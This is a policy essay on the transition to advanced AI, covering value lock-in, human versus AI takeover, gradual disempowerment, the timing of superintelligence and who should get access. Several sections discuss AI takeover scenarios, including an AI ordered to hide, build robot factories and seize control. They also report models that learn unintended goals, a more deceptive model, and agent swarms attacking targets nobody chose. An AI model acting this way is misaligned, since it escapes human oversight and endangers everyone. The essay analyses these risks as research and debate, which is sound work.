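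In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) advises people to ask who is making such a prediction, what data it comes from and who benefits if others believe it. These are good questions, especially when the forecaster's company is about to sell shares. But a conflict of interest doesn't make a prediction false, and MIRI has no AI product to sell. The lack of data is a more serious problem because nobody has seen a transition like this before, so experts can't have a record of predicting how one ends.

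The surveys are also little help in deciding which danger should come first, because most of their questions are about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. A researcher who thought a permanent dictatorship was likely but extinction was not might give a low probability, and would then look less worried than a colleague who feared only misaligned AI.

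## Do the dangers of the transition matter more than what comes after it?

A coup during the transition could do most of its harm long afterwards, whereas a wave of AI-assisted hacking might hardly matter in ten years. It is therefore hard to weigh the dangers of the transition without knowing how much they determine what comes after it. Some people think that nearly all of what comes after depends on a single question.

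### Can people leave everything except alignment to AI?

On the "all or nothing" view, there is little point in working now on how to share power, prevent new weapons or govern space. If people fail to align the first superintelligence, it will take over and their other problems will no longer matter. If they succeed, they can ask it how to solve those problems, and its answers will be better than anyone's today.

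In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against this view, though they accept that it is right about some problems. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, extra searching by hand now will achieve little. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

But other problems will probably arrive before AI can solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to start from nothing. If the group succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence developed later, so nobody else could use that system to restore the old balance of power.

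People would also have very little time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the last century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course. People would not think or act any faster, so a closer comparison may be a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

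Some opportunities also close early. The last major treaty on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the rules governments write in the next few years might still apply when companies start mining asteroids. Institutions are slow even in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends.

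The most interesting of these opportunities depends on nobody knowing who will win. A government that thinks it has a 20% chance of ending up with all of the world's power and resources should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth far more to it than the last. The United States and China therefore both have a reason to agree now that the winner will share, but the winner will no longer have that reason once it has won. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but nobody has shown how an agreement could bind a winner that no one else could force to comply.

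Who gets the AI's help also matters. If only the leaders of one company can consult a superintelligence, they may well ask it how to stay in charge. They might also get bad advice if they have trained it to agree with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. A government in that position could lose an argument with a company simply because the company had better advice.

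This reply to the all-or-nothing view is convincing about the distribution of power, but less so about problems that can wait, such as how to divide up other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest a temporary ban on sending settlers' probes beyond the Solar System, so that people can decide later with better AI advice. The all-or-nothing view is nearly right about such problems, provided that somebody prevents a hasty decision.

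### How the transition could fix what follows

Rulers have always died, and their successors have often disagreed with them. Even the institutions that outlived them slowly changed. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years.

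MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how a dominant government could do this with a constitution. It would train an AI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, then make every military and police robot obey that AI. It would keep copies of the AI's weights in many places, so no accident or attack could destroy them all. The AIs that did the daily work would learn and change, so the government would sometimes load the original to check that their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares consulting the original to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

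Finnveden and colleagues define a lock-in as a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes are still likely, so society could keep changing after one. If it became clear in 2040 that one country would dominate the world for good, that country might still change its laws many times, but much of the uncertainty about the future would be gone.

A lock-in could also happen without a world government, either within one country or through a treaty that two countries' AIs enforce. A ruler could live indefinitely or make copies of himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with his own copies. If rulers could also choose the next generation's preferences, they would not need surveillance, since their subjects would sincerely support them.

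A temporary lead could be enough to gain lasting power. Russia used better weapons to grow from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times as large by 1900, and modern Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. MacAskill and Moorhouse think something similar could happen in space, on a much larger scale. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a country or company that reached the rest of that energy first could dominate the others without attacking them.

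All of this assumes that people can align AI very reliably. If the government got the AI's goal slightly wrong, it would preserve the mistake along with everything else. The economist Robin Hanson adds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that "forever" is the wrong word, because even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet competition from aliens in about a billion years, though that wouldn't help the people living under it. His more important worry is about MacAskill's remedy, a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values, so that no culture entrenches itself too early. Such a power might be difficult to remove afterwards.

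Nate Soares of MIRI faces the same difficulty in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He thinks that whoever happens to be building the first dangerous AI may have to prevent a catastrophe, because there is no competent worldwide effort to do so. But he considers it morally imperative that such a small group not directly decide how the future goes. The group's promise not to do so would be much more believable if it gave up the means of deciding before it had them.

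### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

A lock-in would preserve the winner's values, so it matters who wins. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson, who led the study of AI-enabled coups, questions the assumption that even a bad human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI.

Davidson expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in people when they were advantageous, and that people still often benefit from them. Developers, by contrast, reward their models for being honest and kind, and can watch a model's behaviour and reasoning much more closely than anyone can watch a person's.

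However, neither the average AI nor the average person would seize power. Suppose that scores for how good people's values are follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their values are harder to predict, so their standard deviation is 2. If only those with scores below −2 seize power, the people who do so score about −2.4 on average, and the AI systems about −2.9. In this invented example, AI systems have better values than people on average, but the ones that seize power have worse values than the people who do.

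Davidson thinks this is too simple, because seizing power depends less on someone's ultimate aims than on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still succeed in making it care about people. A person who takes over the world is probably unusually self-obsessed, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which no developer would want an AI to be. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

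Davidson also gives a good reason to doubt this. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward speed and success, and relatively less on being kind. A model trained mostly this way might fill the future with efficient projects that are of no value to anyone, even if it isn't cruel. This is more worrying now than when he wrote in early 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor.

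One reader of the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objects that models often learn a different goal from the one their trainers wanted. For example, a model trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The reader argues that a powerful AI with a goal like this could easily cause human extinction, which hardly any competent person wants. Another reader replies that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but if he could have replaced anyone with a machine, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

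The first reader answers that some hope of a better world remains as long as people are alive, whereas extinction ends it. This is a strong argument against preferring AI takeover, but it is weaker if the dictator never dies and can design his subjects.

According to another comment, alignment research makes the most difference where people would otherwise narrowly fail to align an AI. Such an AI might keep some human values, so the gap between the two kinds of takeover could be smaller in these cases than on average.

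There is too little evidence to say which would be worse, but anyone who thinks they are even roughly equally bad should reject the all-or-nothing view. If a small group has exclusive access to the aligned AI and wants to rule, solving alignment only changes who rules permanently.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if nobody seizes power, everybody has access to advanced AI, and each system does what its user asks.

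They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy, and another is that these systems cannot run without them. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Because governments depend on people, they have also had reasons to provide education and extend political rights. Even harmful ideologies tended to disappear once they ruined the communities that believed in them.

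AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that uses AI to make decisions faster, so even managers who dislike the change will feel pressure to accept it. Young people have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI will soon have, and as fewer people learn those skills, AI becomes more necessary.

Culture could change too. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which became part of the training data for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. An ideology that spread this way could survive even if it was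 terrible for people.

People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but the companies replacing them would have more and more money to influence politicians and public opinion. Aligning each AI with its user does not solve this. A manager may ask for lower costs and a minister for faster decisions, and both may get exactly what they want while people as a group lose influence.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold. People are much richer, but if they started with 90% of all income, they now receive under 3%. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like a golden age. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses then outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford food even though the economy is extremely rich.

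David Duvenaud, who worked on the paper, doubts in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the owners of the AI would stay in control, though they might expect to. The English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment seems the weakest. It would take a long time, and people would have to fail to protect their basic needs over many elections, even though they still had votes, property and AI advisers that could warn them. But Kulveit and colleagues give a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every task. If that is right, people would have the least reason to act while wages were rising, when they would still have the most power to do so.

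Gradual disempowerment is the best reason to think that a safe transition is not enough. Ending exclusive access to advanced AI would not prevent it and could speed it up, because competition between many users of AI drives it. "Gradual Disempowerment" offers some proposals but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

### Avoiding catastrophe or improving what follows

MacAskill compares these priorities with a simple model:

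value of the future = chance of avoiding catastrophe × quality of the future if people avoid it

Quality is a percentage of the best future that people could feasibly reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and the quality is 30%. The value is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Raising the chance to 90% increases the value to 27%, while raising the quality to 40% increases it to 32%. Quality adds more here because the extra ten points count in 80% of cases, whereas ten more points on the chance of avoiding catastrophe add only a further 10% chance of a future with 30% quality.

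In this model, whichever factor is lower has more room for improvement. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives figures close to his own views, with a chance of survival above 80% and quality below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add two percentage points of value, while making quality perfect would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

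His estimate of quality is low because he thinks the best futures are far better than people imagine. People may picture utopia as today's society without its worst problems, but he suspects that such a society is much closer to today's world than to the best possible one. He and Moorhouse also argue that the best futures are a narrow target, which people probably won't hit unless they aim for it. Few people are aiming for it, since most care much more about avoiding a catastrophe that could kill them and their families.

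These figures depend heavily on ethical views. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and prosperous world would already be 90% as good as possible gets the opposite answer. With an 80% chance of survival, removing the risk of catastrophe would then raise the future's expected value by 18 percentage points, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it by only eight.

The two factors also do not correspond to the transition and what comes after it. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value as a failure to survive, which can include AI takeover as well as extinction. But MacAskill lists preventing human power concentration as a way to improve quality, the second factor. Someone who stops a coup during the transition could therefore be working on quality, even though the danger is immediate.

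The model leaves out how hard it is to change each factor, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view. Suppose the same effort could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or the quality by a tenth of a point. With the illustrative figures of 80% and 30%, work on survival would add 0.3 points of value and work on quality only 0.08. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are similarly important.

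Many people doubt that anyone can predictably improve the quality of the distant future. They think the effects of most actions fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies that a history of upheaval does not guarantee that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest in one slot. AI-enforced institutions, very long lives and the settlement of space could similarly bring society to a stable state. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

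He also argues that extinction is less of a special case than it looks. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If each chance is 50%, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would take humanity's place. If these other civilisations were as good as ours, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first seems.

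The same reasoning applies to AI takeover. A misaligned AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run is already predicting that one kind of civilisation will be worse than another. They cannot consistently call such predictions hopeless when comparing two human governments.

This is a good reply to people who care most about AI takeover. But MacAskill's case that early choices could last is stronger than his case that anyone knows which choices are good. Someone who locked in the most enlightened opinions of 1900 would have done a lot of damage. MacAskill seems to agree, since he does not recommend any particular ideal society. He wants to reach "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions carefully. Keeping options open is easier to defend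 than choosing between them, and it requires that no small group closes them during the transition.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether the risk that a bad transition would ruin the future justifies delaying superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe. He counts only the interests of people alive today and sets aside questions such as whether AI systems have moral rights. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

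Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is x, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This result depends on the size of the gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching it immediately would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%.

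But people could also launch it later, after making it safer. In Bostrom's basic model, an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Safety research meanwhile cuts the risk of catastrophe by a constant proportion every year. It is worth waiting as long as another year's progress saves more expected life than another year of deaths costs. With his formula and a starting risk of 50%, the results are as follows:

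| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits come from fairly slow progress, because if it is any slower, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is much faster, the work is soon finished. Valuing distant years less tends to lengthen the wait in this basic model. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor shortens it, since they have less to lose and less time left.

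The basic model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model's death rate is over three times as high because it assumes a constant risk of death, although most people alive are fairly young and their risk will rise later. Assuming a lower death rate over the next few years would justify somewhat longer waits.

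Bostrom then asks when a pause would help most. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once developers have built it but not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He expects safety research to make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then see diminishing returns. For many of the risks and rates of progress he considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

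He is much less confident about real pauses. One that came too early might achieve nothing and make people unwilling to pause again. A pause that exempted national security could move AI research into secret military projects, with less oversight and a higher risk of a coup. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and work on safety until a rival catches up, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself. But with a lead of only a few months, the developer would make the first burst of safety progress and perhaps little of the progress possible in the year after it, unless its rivals agreed to stop too.

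Counting future generations could change the answer completely. Extinction would then be a far greater loss than the deaths of the eight billion people alive now, so a delay of decades could be worthwhile if it made extinction even slightly less likely. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on that view.

The basic model also assumes that everyone benefits from a successful launch, with the average person gaining 1,360 years of life if superintelligence does not kill everyone. But if a few people had exclusive access to it, they would decide who received the treatments. Suppose there was a 50% chance that they kept all the benefits for themselves and left everyone else with their usual 40 remaining years. An immediate launch would still increase most people's life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 94%, so the possibility of exclusion barely changes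 whether to launch at all. It also barely changes when to launch, because it roughly halves both what people gain and what they lose by waiting. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises only from 9.4 to 9.6 years. But if the delay also gave people time to secure a fair share of the benefits, they would have a reason to wait even after the AI itself was safe.

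## Should access be widened early or kept narrow for longer?

Giving many more people early access to superintelligence could keep a few people from deciding who benefits from it, but it would also give dangerous abilities to people who want to cause harm. Narrow access limits misuse and gives safety researchers more time, while giving a small group power over everyone else.

Fear of AI can itself concentrate power. In an August interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI worried that people frightened of losing control of AI would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and that a handful of companies would end up controlling it. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a criticism of Anthropic. In a memo to staff quoted in PBS's *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*, an OpenAI executive said more bluntly that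 Anthropic's story rested partly on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". OpenAI's argument is partly marketing, since it competes with Anthropic and restricts some of its own models, but the worry is reasonable.

### Keeping dangerous AI from spreading

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to cooperate on keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, even while the great powers compete. They model this on the control of nuclear materials. Governments would track advanced chips, partly by having the chips report their location, to stop smugglers from supplying terrorists or pariah states. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft and build safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, much as companies that make synthetic DNA refuse orders for known pathogens.

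Hendrycks and colleagues think the engineering is the easier part. Adding location software to a chip is a well-defined task, but governments also have to enforce the export controls and report suspicious shipments to their allies.

The comparison with uranium fails once a model's weights are public, because anyone can copy the weights at almost no cost. Keeping track of chips could still stop a terrorist group from running the model on a large scale. But because the computing cost of a fixed task falls so quickly, non-proliferation can only delay the spread of most abilities. The delay is valuable if people use it to prepare, as the idea of an adaptation buffer suggests.

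### Could the world survive many obedient AIs?

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that wide access could end in disaster even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. He expects the leaders of the first AGI projects to build systems that follow their orders, because they like power and obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. If nobody stops other groups from doing the same, more and more people will own an AI that can improve itself. Eventually, one of them will tell it to hide, build robot factories, make itself smarter and take over.

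Herd compares wide access to advanced AI to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each owner fears that somebody else will attack first, and the losers get no second chance. The number of owners also keeps growing.

Suppose each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering such an attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five owners (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 63% with 100. Even with five owners, the chance of an attack within ten years is about 40%. These numbers are invented, but they fit Herd's view that the world could survive a handful of such AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He notes that nuclear weapons have created a similar situation, and that only nine countries have them so far.

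The calculation counts every attack as a success. Herd cites Eli Tyre on when attacks would be likely to succeed. Attackers would need an advantage over defenders, or the more intelligent side would have to win whether it was attacking or defending. The means of attack would also have to be cheap or easy to develop in secret. Both conditions could hold for an engineered virus. A secret robot army is much less plausible for now because the factories, materials and electricity it would need are hard to hide. Herd suggests that it could be built underground or even away from Earth, but either would probably take long enough for others to notice and respond.

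### Pivotal acts and their critics

A pivotal act is meant to let a small group use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The group would have to act before its rivals caught up.

Herd doubts that the first AGI could do this cleanly. It would probably have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lose their nerve. But after discussing the post with readers, he concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably try it anyway, because letting the technology spread would seem even worse.

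One reader pointed out a tension in Herd's argument. If whoever attacks first usually wins, then a pivotal act, which is a kind of first attack, should not be so difficult. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be bloody. Decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first to act might well be the most ruthless. This resolves the tension, but it is also a good reason not to rely on pivotal acts.

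The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a company intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force, other companies and governments have reason to fear it, race against it and refuse to cooperate with it. Its own employees may not trust it. Critch accepts that the world may need to stop some AI projects, but thinks it matters who does so. A company could show governments evidence of the danger and leave the enforcement to them.

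This objection has become more persuasive as AI has become more important to national security. If rival states are prepared to sabotage each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe, even a rumour of such a plan could provoke an attack on the company. A pivotal act would also be harder now than when MIRI's researchers first discussed it. It would have to stop several American companies, their Chinese competitors and anyone improving an open-weight model, and the leading company might have only a few months to do it.

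### Cotra's same-access rule

Cotra is interested in a rule that would require a company to offer outsiders any AI model it uses internally, for sale. The police, the army and rival companies could then defend themselves with AI as good as the leading company's, even if none of them could build it.

The rule would also affect models that a company decides not to release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not prevent the company from using the model internally. Under Cotra's rule, OpenAI would have had to either sell the model or stop using it. The rule would need an exception for safety testing, since researchers cannot study a dangerous model without running it.

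However, a right to buy access does not guarantee equal access. A company that owns the data centres could run a million copies of its model at cost and charge outsiders so much that they could afford only a few. Regulators would have to look at which models the company sold, what it charged, and how it divided its computing power. Cotra says a third party would need to verify compliance.

Dangerous abilities are a harder problem, which Cotra's post does not discuss. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to offer the model to everyone as soon as its staff began using it, or stop using it. The company had no safeguards it trusted then, and most of the serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed in late May. Selling the model to everyone in April would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders.

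Wide access is more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity, because people cannot protect themselves against a new virus by installing a patch, and one malicious customer could be enough to cause an outbreak. Banning even internal use of a model that could help create such a virus might be tolerable for ordinary work, but it would also block research on vaccines and detection.

The rule could let companies sell a version with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable. But a company that decides which abilities are too dangerous to sell could also withhold the ones that would help it gain power, such as political strategy or AI research. A better rule would have an outside body set a short list of exceptions, and would require the company to give some independent users, perhaps including a competitor, the unrestricted model. This would preserve most of the protection against a secret lead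 without allowing companies to sell help with biological weapons.

### The defence of open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights goes further than selling access, because the developer cannot take the model back. Wheatley reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to publish weights to avoid losing customers to Chinese companies. Nvidia also has a commercial interest because it sells chips to people who run these models.

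A better argument is that nobody can switch off a model that people run on their own computers. When the June export controls cut off Fable 5, a hospital with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model's internals, which gives them a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions can make society more fragile, and Barak worries about reserving the best models for a few.

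The drawback of open-weight models is that users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. Some of the autumn's attackers used cheap open-weight models partly for this reason. If a developer discovered a month after publication that its model could help somebody make a virus, the developer could do very little. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and in July it declined to endorse such models.

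### Defenders first, approved users and staged release

Developers also have options between keeping a model to themselves and giving it to everyone. One is differential access, where people who will use an ability for protection get it earlier or more fully, as Project Glasswing did for software. Developers can also approve users individually by checking who they are and what they plan to do, or release a model in stages, widening access as they learn about the risks. These approaches overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic began with a list of defenders and later took applications.

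Differential access works best when defenders can make lasting improvements before attackers catch up. If maintainers fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, 48% would still be open after seven months, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Doubling the head start to 14 months would leave 23% open. Keeping the head start at seven months but doubling the repair rate to 20% would leave 21% open. Paying for more maintainers could therefore reduce open flaws as much as seven more months of exclusive access would, without leaving a small group in control for longer.

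In biology, the defenders include vaccine makers and companies that screen DNA orders. Early access could help them, but manufacturing and trials would take up much of the head start. Persuasion has no obvious group of defenders. A developer that gave a highly persuasive model only to governments, even for protection, could easily make things worse.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. An intelligence agency protects its own country's computers and breaks into other people's, and a security firm may sell its services to a repressive government. The company or official who decides gains influence over everyone who depends on the decision.

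Staged release, by contrast, lets problems show up among hundreds of users before the model reaches millions, while the developer can still withdraw it. The danger is that developers may never move to the last stage. They could reduce this risk by committing in advance to a date for wider access and having to justify any delay to an independent body. They could still respond to problems found along the way, but they could not keep a model restricted simply by doing nothing.

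### One central project or several competing ones?

A government could merge its leading AI companies into one project or let them compete. Merging them would end the race between those companies, and the project could use more of its lead to work on safety. Cotra points out that keeping several companies at the same level makes the race closer and leaves each one less slack to work on alignment. Keeping them level would also be difficult to arrange.

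But a merger would not end the race with other countries. China might see a single American project as a bid for dominance and either hurry to catch up or sabotage it. A national project under pressure from the president to win might be no more careful than a company under pressure from its investors.

It is also unclear which arrangement would be more secure. A thief who wants a leading model needs to breach only one company. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of losing its model, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance, and a government could probably protect it better. But that project would attract every foreign intelligence service, and a theft would give away the combined work of all five companies.

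Having several projects has a clear advantage over having one, because they can check one another's power. Customers can change suppliers, employees can leave for a competitor, and each company's AI is good enough to examine the others' models for hidden aims. A single project would have no comparable project to examine its work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded in 2024 that merging the West's projects would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate so much power.

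Keeping the companies separate seems right for now. The case for merging them depends on the race being so dangerous that only a merger would slow it down. Separate companies could agree on common safety standards and a slower pace, which would keep some of the checks and remove some of the pressure to race. The leading companies tried to do this in September 2026.

### Would a slowdown entrench the largest companies?

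In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). On 24 August, NPR reported that OpenAI would take more time over its most advanced models, amid concern about AI agents going rogue (*OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, 2026).

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

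He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported the essay's general direction within nine hours of its publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

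Critics suspected that the companies wanted to protect their position. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar concern that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies' hold on power just as many others were trying to catch up.

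On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wanted the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least enable them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's call for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

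Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, their competitors get closer, which is what Sacks and others fear China would do. If everyone has to slow down equally, a company six months behind has no way to catch up. The leaders also benefit if only large companies can afford to follow the rules. An American law could hold back small American developers while leaving Chinese ones free to continue. Limits that applied only to the most capable models would avoid much of this harm.

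Rejecting a slowdown would not produce an open market either. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* explains that large companies already have an advantage because they control computing, data and distribution. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant suppliers of the models that other businesses build on. Their position may get stronger if progress speeds up, since a lead of a few months would then be worth more.

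In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more convincingly that Amodei would let the industry police itself. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who sits in Anthropic's office and earns a fifth of what its employees do may soon apply for a job there. Karpf compares this arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. He would rather have the government enforce the rules. He is probably right that evaluators need legal powers and independent funding, but government enforcement also needs limits, as the June directive showed.

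Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but he also accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China. Judging by open-weight models, that lead was only about four to seven months in computer security. Companies in democratic countries therefore could not safely slow down for a year or two unless China slowed down too.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This partly answers Karpf, because Congress would make the rules. Amodei still opposes a complete pause.

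### Which abilities should spread first?

It helps to ask how much damage many people could do with an ability and how much power it would give a few people who kept it to themselves. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Ability | Danger if many have it | Danger if only a few have it | Most promising approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | High until people fix the flaws | High | Defenders first, then everyone within months |
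| Designing biological weapons | Very high | Moderate | Narrow access for as long as possible |
| Persuasion and political strategy | Moderate | High | Wide access early |
| Designing and controlling weapons | High | Very high | Narrow access under several independent institutions |
| AI research | High | Very high | Wider access together with limits on speed |

The case for narrow access is clearest for AI that could help make biological weapons. One attack could kill millions, defences take a long time to build, and a virus is too hard to aim to be much use for ruling a country. For AI that advises on political strategy, the argument mostly favours wide access. If every party has an excellent AI adviser, none gains much over the others, but a president who had the only one could use it to outmanoeuvre the courts and the opposition.

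Access is hardest to decide for AI research. If only one company can use AI to improve AI, it may gain a lead that nobody can close. Giving everybody that ability would add competitors to the race and make it more likely that somebody loses control of their AI. Slowing AI research down helps with both problems, because a short lead is worth less when progress is slower. Cotra's rule would complement a slowdown by making it harder for a company to speed ahead in secret.

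The same model can have all of these abilities, so developers cannot always release one ability and hold back another. A company that runs a model on its own computers can let it answer questions about election strategy and block questions about viruses, but the company cannot do this reliably once it publishes the weights. Developers can try to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but a sufficiently capable model might work out some of what is missing. The argument for open weights is therefore strongest for models that would be safe even without their safeguards.

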